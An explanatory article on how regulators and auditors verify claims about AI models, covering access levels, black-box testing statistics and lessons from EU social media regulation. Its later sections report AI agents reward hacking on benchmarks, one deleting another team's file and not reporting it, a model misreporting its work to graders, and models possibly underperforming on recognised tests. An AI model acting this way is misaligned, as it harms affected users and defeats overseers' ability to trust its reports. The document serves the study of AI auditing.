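# How far outside regulators can verify what AI models do, how they were trained and how they work inside

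## What it means to verify a claim about an AI model

To verify a claim about an AI model is to establish that the claim is true using evidence beyond the word of the model's developer (the company that trains the model and usually also runs it for the public). Outsiders such as regulators, auditors and academic researchers do this work, and they mostly cannot inspect the model freely. Demand for this work is growing. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point to recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union as signs of momentum towards compulsory audits and related assessments.

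Verification differs from evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A score of 70% on a chemistry exam is an evaluation result. Someone who uses that score to check a claim, such as that the model knows less chemistry than a first-year student, is doing verification. An audit is broader than either. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe it as a qualified party's examination of a company's records, technology and statements, so that others can trust that the statements are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

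### How a developer builds and serves a model

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. To produce them, the developer first collects and cleans an immense amount of text. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model predicts the next piece of a text and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and rewards preferred outputs, which turns it into something like an assistant. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, and the public gets one of these or several in turn.

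A regulator that tests an AI product is testing more than the model's weights. The developer adds a system prompt, which is written instructions that the model receives before the user's words. It also adds filters, often smaller AI models called classifiers, to screen requests and replies, and it may connect the model to web search or other tools. Other companies' software can reach the same weights through an API, an interface for sending requests to the model, where the instructions and filters may be different. The developer can change any of these parts without retraining the model or renaming the product.

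So "the model" can mean several things in practice. In June 2026 Anthropic launched the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, lacked some of those safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on. The company said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions and that users would be told whenever Opus 4.8 answered instead. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent testing organisations could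 not fully evaluate Fable 5 because some of their test prompts were refused or passed to the weaker model. A score for "Fable 5" might therefore describe the weights alone, the weights with their filters, or a mix of two models.

### Claims about behaviour, training and internal workings

A regulator may need to check three kinds of claims about an AI model. Claims about behaviour concern what the model outputs for a given input (for example, "this chatbot refuses to write malware"). Claims about training concern the model's history ("we did not train it on private medical records"). Claims about internal workings concern what happens between input and output ("this loan model does not use an applicant's ethnicity to calculate its score").

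The sorting matters because a claim of one kind can be true while a related claim of another kind is false. A model may have trained on thousands of medical records and never repeat one. A loan model may approve two ethnic groups at equal rates, and so pass a simple statistical test, while relying on ethnicity in its reasoning. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn of this kind of case in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Evidence for one kind of claim can sometimes support another. If a chatbot recites an unpublished patient file word for word, its behaviour is strong evidence about its training. Developers also tend to combine claims. "We removed the dangerous biology papers, so the model cannot help make a weapon" contains one claim about training and another about behaviour, and proof of the removal would not show that the model cannot help make a weapon.

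### Why presence is easier to show than absence

One example can prove that a model is able to do something. If a model writes a working program that breaks into a computer, later failures don't change the fact that it was able to. But no finite set of tests can prove that a model will never write such a program. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

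It is hard to verify what a model does partly because there are so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10^100 different prompts only twenty pieces long. Testers can instead sample *n* conversations at random from real use. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting that chance at 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So 3,000 conversations without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above one in 1,000. A service with a million such conversations a day could still fail a thousand times daily. The calculation also assumes random sampling, whereas people who want harmful output choose their prompts deliberately.

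Testers may also not know how to bring an ability out. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from an earlier generation of models. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases on a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. A project called Naptime then gave the model better supporting software without changing its weights, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on a single attempt and in all of them with several attempts. The 5% result was far below what the model could do. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it.

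Tests of safeguards have the same problem. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past all of the model's protections. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, nonetheless made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

Regulators often don't need proof that a model can never do something dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, when the concern is misuse by people, evaluators in principle only need to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. They think current evaluations fall short of this standard. Private access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or permission to train it further, would help evaluators, unless attackers gain the same advantage from stolen weights. It is also hard to confirm that a developer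 never used a certain dataset, because an auditor has to know that the records cover every relevant training run. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem.

### What an outsider can see

How much an outsider can verify depends on their access. To describe kinds of access, Casper and colleagues borrowed the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for access to material about the model.

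| Access | What the outsider sees | A check that it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The inputs sent and the outputs returned | Send thousands of prompts and grade the replies |
| Grey-box | The same, plus limited extra signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Measure how close a refusal came to being an answer |
| White-box | The weights, and the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input) | Search for the internal source of a behaviour, or train the model further to expose a dormant ability |
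| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs, internal test results, documents and staff | Search the training data for medical records |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three kinds of access, rather than a deeper level of them. An auditor with only the weights cannot read the training data from them, and an auditor with only documents cannot query the model. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the weights but cannot copy them.

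Researchers define the levels of access differently, and they differ most on "grey-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to logs and system prompts but not to the model's internals. A company that runs another firm's model has this kind of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes some activations and the ability to train the model on new data, which Casper and colleagues reserve for white-box or near-white-box access. Readers of a "grey-box" audit therefore need a list of what the auditors could access to understand what the label means.

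*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because this yields concrete evidence about the actual system being audited. How much more an auditor needs depends on the claim. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into a model each could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing further into the model when the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing further was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. In a third experiment, on spotting lies by four large language models, the crucial gain came from the first step into the models' hidden layers. The first two experiments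 used small classifiers the team had built, so the relative importance of these factors may be different for the largest commercial models.

### Who does the checking

Regulators are public bodies with legal powers to demand information and to punish, but they are also outsiders. *AI Forensics* describes a regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator, who depends on the developer's cooperation for any deeper access.

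Auditors judge a model or a company against stated criteria, and their powers come from a contract or from a law that requires the audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that under the EU's AI Act, for example, member states designate independent organisations, called "notified bodies", to assess certain high-risk systems such as facial recognition. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They cite a warning from aviation, where the US regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, before two of the planes crashed and killed 346 people.

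Evaluators run tests, often at the developer's invitation, and generally have only the powers agreed with the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of work that uses non-public information. Researchers and journalists have no special powers and little access, but the most freedom to publish. ProPublica, a news organisation, had no regulator's mandate when it found racial bias in COMPAS, a program the US justice system uses to predict reoffending. These roles overlap, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that none gives a complete view. A developer's staff can examine the model most closely, but researchers and users encounter behaviour that controlled tests miss.

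### Four questions to ask of any check

Verifying a claim about an AI model involves asking exactly what is being claimed, what evidence bears on it, who produced that evidence, and whether anyone could have altered it. These questions apply to a developer's safety report as much as to a campaigner's exposé. A hypothetical example is the claim "this chatbot does not give minors instructions for self-harm".

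Nobody could check the claim "This chatbot does not give minors instructions for self-harm" as it stands, because its terms are ambiguous. "This chatbot" might be the app with a teenager's account, the app with an adult's account, or the API. A "minor" might be someone who registered as 13 or a child who lied about their age. "Does not" might mean never or hardly ever. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats an audit as weighing evidence against a specified claim, a scope and criteria for success. With all three specified, the claim might be that, in the teen version of the app as served in November 2026, fewer than one in 1,000 test conversations from accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds produces a reply that two clinicians, working separately, class as instructions for self-harm.

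*Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened three ChatGPT accounts for simulated 13-year-olds. Within two minutes, one of them had received advice on how to injure herself "safely". That one reply is enough to disprove a claim that ChatGPT, as it was in August 2025, never gave teenagers advice on self-harm. The group then sent its 60 prompts 20 times each through the API and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. This figure bears less directly on the claim because it also covers eating disorders and substance abuse, and because the responses came from the API rather than a teenager's app. The group also wrote the prompts to test for harmful responses, so the figure does not estimate how often real teenagers receive them.

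CCDH also graded the replies itself, and it campaigns for regulation of AI companies. Its results may still be right, but a regulator would want the full replies and the marking rules so that someone else could grade them again. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, would have the opposite incentive if it ran the test. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, ranked by how much the auditor has to take on trust from the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception.

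A tester could edit a transcript, and a developer that knows the test prompts could, as Casper and colleagues warn, correct the replies to those prompts without fixing the underlying flaw. Results also become outdated when the product changes. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections, on 18 August 2026, so the 2025 results describe an older service. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published that October by an arm of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, drew on more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some were worse in the new mode. The testers received no parental alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen parent-linked accounts. These findings will become outdated too.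 Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it lapses.

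## How outsiders check social media, and where AI models differ

For years before chatbots became popular, researchers and regulators were trying to verify what social media companies do, often because of complaints similar to those now made about AI. When Google's Gemini model produced images of racially diverse Nazis in early 2024, critics accused Google of bias against conservatives. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) notes that Facebook had faced the same accusation almost a decade earlier.

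A platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X stores its users' posts and uses software called a recommender system to choose which of them each person sees. The recommender typically scores posts by how likely the person is to watch, like or reply to them, and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top of the person's feed. Outsiders need more than one method to find out what is on the platform, what the recommender shows to whom, and how it affects people.

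### Methods for studying platforms

The simplest method is to collect public posts, by hand or with a program that copies the contents of web pages (called scraping). Researchers can do this without the company's help, and they still have a copy if someone later deletes a post. The copy proves that the post existed and what it said, but doesn't show who saw it. Scrapers also miss private groups, direct messages and anything the company has already removed, and many platforms forbid scraping in their terms of service.

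Researchers use test accounts to study the recommender. A team might register ten accounts as 13-year-old girls, have five linger on dieting videos and five on football videos, and count the videos about extreme weight loss that each group receives in a week. Because the team controls what the accounts do, it can reasonably attribute a large difference between the groups to their viewing habits. But these accounts have no friends or years of history, and the researchers chose how long they would linger. The experiment shows what the platform can serve to a 13-year-old girl, which may be quite different from what most girls that age receive.

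Data donation comes closer to showing what real users see. Volunteers install a browser extension that records their feed, or ask the company for a copy of their data (EU privacy law gives them this right) and pass it to researchers. But people willing to hand over their TikTok history probably differ from people who refuse, and a few hundred volunteers may never encounter a rare but serious harm.

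Some companies offer a research API that lets approved academics request posts and statistics in bulk. This can supply far more data than scraping, but the company decides who may use the API, how much they may request and what it returns. L. K. Seiling coordinates the DSA40 Collaboratory, a German initiative that tracks researchers' applications for data. In Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, Seiling warns that even approved researchers have no guarantee of good data. Colleagues often can't reproduce the data a researcher got from an API, so they can't check the work for errors. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which the data that companies shared did not match what users experienced.

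Ad libraries are public databases of the advertisements on a platform. They let researchers and regulators find ads they might otherwise never see because advertisers aimed them at other people, such as pensioners in another city. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced its Ad Library in 2018, and Google and others soon launched their own. A search can prove that a particular ad ran, but it doesn't reliably show how common such ads are, because the results depend on the search terms and on which ads the company has added and kept.

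In a partnership, the company gives academics internal data or runs experiments with them. Only the company can change the recommender for a random group of real users and compare that group with everyone else, which is the best way to find out whether the recommender causes an effect. The academics then depend on the company to provide the data, run the experiment and report accurately what it did.

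### When the company controls the evidence

Two partnerships with Facebook went wrong in ways that the academics could not easily detect. One was Social Science One, which academics launched with the company in 2018 to study, among other things, the links shared on Facebook. The company repeatedly delayed the data, and the large dataset it eventually released left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not infer. Researchers learned of this only in 2021, after some had published work based on the data. An Italian academic had noticed that the figures did not match a separate report Facebook had made public. Without that report, the error might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

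The other partnership studied the 2020 US election. In one experiment, the researchers gave some Facebook users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the ordinary, ranked feed. They found little effect on political attitudes. But Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, and these changed the ranked feed during the study. Godinot and colleagues list this among the incidents that show how hard it is to conduct a trustworthy audit. The result may still be correct for the feed people had in those months, but it is weaker evidence about the feed before or after the emergency measures.

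Meta's treatment of its Ad Library in Japan is more troubling, because the company acted with the regulators' searches in mind. Reuters described the case using internal Meta documents, in an investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished. In 2024 Japanese regulators were upset by scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff realised that the regulators were searching the Ad Library as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams.

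Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from the library and the platforms. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

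Meta replied that removing scam ads is not misleading, because it deletes them from its whole system, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. Each deletion did remove a real scam, but the regulators were using their searches as a sample, and the sample stopped being representative once Meta specifically removed the ads those searches found. Suppose 20,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 200 of them. If Meta deletes those 200, the searches will find no scam ads even though 99% of them are still running.

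The company extended the tactic to other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, using lists for each country of keywords that regulators might search for. It also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which hid past fraudulent ads.

Meta had much better evidence than the regulators. It calculated that before Taiwan made verification compulsory, about 18% of its advertising there, worth some $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or banned products. No outsider could have worked that out from the Ad Library. It also took leaked documents for the public to learn that Meta had cleaned up the search results, because clean results look the same whether a company has removed all its scam ads or only the ones a regulator would find.

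AI developers who know an auditor's prompts could do the same. Godinot and colleagues use the Japanese case to argue that auditors should hide which questions count.

Appel concludes from earlier access programmes that researchers need funding, staff, good documentation, permission to publish and access that does not suddenly end. They also need legal protection, often called a safe harbour, so that a company can't sue them for legitimate research. These conditions would have helped with delays and obstruction, but the Japanese regulators would still not have known that someone was cleaning up their search results.

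### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, makes some outside scrutiny compulsory. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counted 28 such services in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). Each service must assess the "systemic risks" it creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, elections and mental health, and act to reduce them. The Commission supervises these services together with national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators, and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

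Article 37 requires each of these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. It chooses the auditors, but the Act bars firms that have recently sold it other services related to what they are auditing. The auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, they recommend changes, and the company has a month to say how it will make them or explain why it won't. The company must publish the report, although it can remove confidential information.

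These audits cover the risk assessments, and the European Commission has provisionally found serious fault with Meta's. In December 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that Meta appeared to have failed to protect users from scam ads. Millions of deceptive ads had been viewed billions of times in the EU. The Commission thinks that Meta did not properly assess how likely or severe this risk was, even though the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. If the Commission confirms this, either the auditors missed the weakness or their reports did not get Meta to fix it. The Commission's suggested remedies include advertiser verification, which Meta had tried to avoid in Japan.

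For that case, the Commission used public evidence, material from inside Meta, the company's answers to formal questions, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. Article 40 also lets it ask a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them.

The same article gives researchers two routes to data. Under Article 40(12), they can ask a company directly for data that is publicly accessible on its service, such as posts and their view counts. Under Article 40(4), "vetted" researchers can apply through a national regulator for data that is not public. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to consider first whether public data would meet their needs.

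The rule on public data has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, and it led to the first decision that a company had broken the Act. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* explains that the decision also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and unreliable ad repository. The Commission objected that X's terms banned researchers from scraping and that its official application process created further obstacles for them. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* also lists slow reviews and tight quotas among the obstacles.

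The decision settled several points that platforms had disputed. A company cannot use prices to restrict research, and it cannot ban scraping by contract. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that it also cannot reject people solely because they are not affiliated with an institution. X had turned away applicants from outside the EU on data-protection grounds, but the Commission said that the research must concern the EU and the applicants need not be based there. X had 90 working days to fix its researcher access and ad repository, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

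Meta and TikTok face similar complaints. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Burdensome procedures may have left researchers with partial or unreliable data (PPC Land, *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*). Meta denied any breach and said it had already improved its tools. TikTok argued that looser safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*).

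More than a year later, the Meta finding on researcher access is still open. Meta's settlement with the Commission on 30 November 2026 did not resolve it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). That settlement covered another part of the case, and in it Meta gave a binding promise to make illegal posts easier to report. TikTok settled a separate case about advertising transparency in December 2025.

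How often platforms refuse researchers is hard to establish. Of the 46 applications the DSA40 Collaboratory tracked, platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14. TikTok approved 11 of 13, while X rejected 11 of 23. A researcher's blog, snurb.info, puts X's rejection rate much higher, at about three quarters. The Collaboratory relies on researchers to report their own results, and Seiling thinks the true rejection rate is higher than its figures show.

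Researchers could not request non-public data until late October 2025, and the process has been slow. One team applied for TikTok data on the day the EU's application portal opened. About 80 working days later, it heard that it had failed five of the seven criteria. The team's account, *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026), lists among the reasons that it had not proved that its members were researchers, that they were independent of commercial interests or that they would handle the data securely. Two of them had earlier taken part in a pilot of the process. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that by May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and nobody had yet obtained any data.

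By September at least one organisation had obtained vetted access. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is using it to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. It wants to know whether they threaten media diversity by drawing readers away from news sites.

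### Social media and AI models, feature by feature

Appel compares generative AI with social media on 21 features and gives the same answer for both on 12. For example, both learn patterns from data, and both reach decisions through hidden processes. Appel concludes from this that, for regulation, most of the differences are of degree rather than kind. An outsider trying to verify a claim needs a slightly different comparison.

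| Feature | Social media | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Public or private | Many posts are public; messages and closed groups are private | Nearly all conversations are private |
| Lasting record | A public post stays up until someone removes it, but the feed that each person saw leaves no public trace | The developer may keep logs; outsiders have only what users save or share |
| Repeating a test under controlled conditions | Difficult, because the available posts and other people's behaviour keep changing | Easy through an API, while the developer keeps the same version available |
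| Personalisation | Strong, based on each user's history | Weak in a new API session; stronger in an app that remembers earlier conversations |
| Randomness | Feeds vary for reasons that outsiders can't control | Replies vary, but outsiders can measure the variation by repeating a prompt |
| Unannounced changes | The company can alter the ranking at any time | The developer can alter the weights, instructions or filters at any time |
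| Where the harm lies | In a user's post, or in the ranking that spreads it | Mostly in what the model itself writes |

Some of Appel's answers leave out differences that matter for verification. Appel correctly marks both social media and AI as recording what users do, but the companies hold those records. Social media also leaves a large public record, while chatbots leave almost none.

Appel also treats AI models as moderating content before users see it and social media platforms as moderating it afterwards, but platforms do both. The Reuters investigation mentions ads that Meta had blocked in advance. A recommender can also place a post too low to reach a user, who is then unable to notice that it is missing, as they might with a deleted post. Appel acknowledges this downranking but calls it occasional.

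Social media feeds can also vary unpredictably, which casts doubt on the claim that AI models bring new difficulties for auditors because they are probabilistic, unlike "traditional, deterministic social media algorithms". A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. The formula that scores a single post may work this way, but a feed's inputs include every new post and what millions of other people have just done, so they are never quite the same twice. Platforms also assign users at random to trial versions of the recommender, and may add some posts at random to find out whether people like them. Two test accounts that behave identically can therefore see different things. What users see can also depend on events in other countries. When Taiwan's verification rule blocked scam ads there, Meta's system showed more of them to people elsewhere.

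A language model is more predictable than its varying replies suggest. For a given text, the weights produce a probability for each possible next word-piece, and these probabilities are almost the same every time. Most of the randomness enters afterwards, when software picks one according to those probabilities. Some APIs let the user turn this randomness off, although tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic can still change a reply. A tester can also repeat the prompt. If 2% of the replies to a prompt are harmful, trying it 200 times instead of once cuts the chance of missing the problem from 98% to less than 2%.

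Appel is right that one test of an AI model proves little, but so does one look at a social media feed. An AI model is usually easier than a feed to test again under the same conditions.

The evidence a regulator needs also depends on whether the harm lies in a single item or in a series of them. For an illegal post, a copy of the post may be enough. Harm from ranking is harder to prove because each video may be innocuous alone. In November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its main feed over what Euronews called a "rabbit hole effect" (*EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Evidence of such an effect has to cover a whole sequence of videos. A chatbot's reply is more like an illegal post because one transcript can show the harm, although the company's own product, rather than a user, wrote it. Some chatbot harms build up over weeks of conversation, which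 makes them more like harm from a feed.

### Are AI models easier or harder to check?

AI models are arguably easier to check than social media. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot thousands of times, changing one word at a time to see what difference it makes. To test for sex discrimination, a researcher can submit the same CV under the names Peter and Petra and compare the advice. On a social network, a researcher who wants to know how quickly the company removes death threats has to wait for somebody to post one, or post one and risk frightening people, whereas a chatbot test involves no bystanders. The campaigners who sent each of 60 prompts to ChatGPT 20 times could not have run an equivalent test on a social media feed. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can keep a copy that the developer can't change.

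Chatbots can be harder to check than social media in one respect, because outsiders see only their own conversations. When a false story spreads on Facebook, journalists come across it, other users dispute it, and researchers can count the public copies. If a chatbot gives 10,000 people the wrong date for an election, each of them reads it alone and may have no reason to doubt it. A researcher can ask the chatbot for the date and check the answer, but doesn't know how many people asked, how they phrased the question, or what information the chatbot had stored about them.

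Moderation is also harder to see in AI models than on social media. Appel notes that a developer can train a model to avoid certain information without the user realising, because the model still replies.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. Outsiders can check what an AI model does with a given prompt more easily than what a recommender does with a given user, but they have more trouble finding out what AI models are telling the public. A regulator needs to know this to judge how many people a fault has harmed. Sending more test prompts won't reveal it, so estimating failure rates in real use requires a sample of real conversations. Users could donate theirs, as they do with their feeds, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and those with the most sensitive conversations are probably the least likely to share them. TikTok's privacy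 objection would be even stronger if researchers asked an AI developer for its logs.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU will soon see how well its platform rules work for a chatbot. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, its first such designation of an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess risks, pay for yearly audits and give researchers access to data.

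It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do this, but it also answers many questions without searching. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine say the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which covered the social network but not the messaging. They think the chat function arguably counts as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. Even if it doesn't, they argue, the assessment should look at how the underlying model affects search answers, from its training data to the sources it cites.

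The right to public data may be much less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying X. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it will cover whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but hardly any ChatGPT conversations are public, while X has an enormous number of public posts. Researchers who want to know what the chatbot tells other people will probably need vetted access. They will have to show why they need the data and that they can keep it secure, and OpenAI will be able to ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose confidential information.

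OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of its ads. A few weeks before the designation, it announced that advertisers could use ChatGPT across Europe. Regulators will be able to search the repository for scams, as Japanese regulators did with Meta's. They would be wise to check the results against user complaints and the company's internal figures, because OpenAI may be able to see what they search for.

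## Testing a model's behaviour through its outputs

A regulator with an ordinary ChatGPT account can run a black-box evaluation by sending prompts, reading the replies and counting how often the model shows a particular behaviour. OpenAI doesn't have to cooperate or even know about the test. But the count covers only the tester's own conversations, and regulators usually care about how the model behaves with other users.

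### How a black-box evaluation works

An election authority that wants to find out whether a chatbot misinforms voters must first decide what to count, such as wrong registration deadlines, missing identity requirements or failures to mention the official website. The States United Democracy Center's *Research Finds AI Connects Voters With Authoritative Election Information Less Than 50%* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time. This figure is not an error rate, because a reply can give the right deadline without mentioning the website.

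Next, the authority writes its prompts. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, illustrates the scale. For each of ten US states, ISD wrote 15 ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote, and five adversarial ones about disputed claims and past controversies. It tested the default consumer models of six developers and compared their answers in English and Spanish. It collected 2,400 replies, or 400 per model, which works out at one reply to each prompt in each language.

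Collecting one reply per prompt is a sensible way to estimate an overall error rate, because 400 different questions cover more of what voters ask than 20 questions repeated 20 times. But one reply can't show whether the model gets a question wrong every time or only, say, one time in ten. To measure that, the tester has to send the same prompt repeatedly, preferably in a new conversation each time.

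Then someone has to grade the replies. Human graders are slow, so testers increasingly use another AI model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used one to look for cheating in its tests of AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a command line). It checked the grader against examples of cheating that people had identified to estimate how many cases the grader missed. It treats its results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every successful cheat that its tool reported. This removes false alarms, but to find cheats that the tool missed, people also have to read a sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

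People can also be wrong when they overrule the grader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running a cheating benchmark on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The graders marked some runs as cheating, but the model's account of its work sounded so honest that peralice at first blamed bugs in the graders. When peralice looked more closely, the numbers the model reported using differed from the ones in its code.

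Finally, the authority calculates the error rate and its uncertainty. If 12 of 400 replies contain a wrong deadline, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 5.2%. The authority therefore could not safely rank this chatbot below another with an estimated rate of 2%. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling, not for careless grading or prompts that no voter would write.

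### The rule of three

Statisticians call the earlier calculation the rule of three. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

| Independent tests, no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
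| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The table gives upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The limit also rises if the grader misses some failures. If it catches only half of them, 3,000 replies with no reported failures rule out only failure rates above 0.2%.

A more common mistake is to treat repeated tests as independent. A tester who sends 100 prompts 30 times each has 3,000 replies but has tried only 100 questions. If the model always fails on the same 2% of questions, a random set of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them, and repeating the set doesn't change that.

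### Gray Swan's cheating test

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes a benchmark of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task in a way that satisfies an automatic check. The benchmark scores 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

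OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly reaching GPT-6.2 Astra's score at one end and Gemini 4 Neon's at the other. Buyers can't conclude much from small differences near the top of the ranking, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

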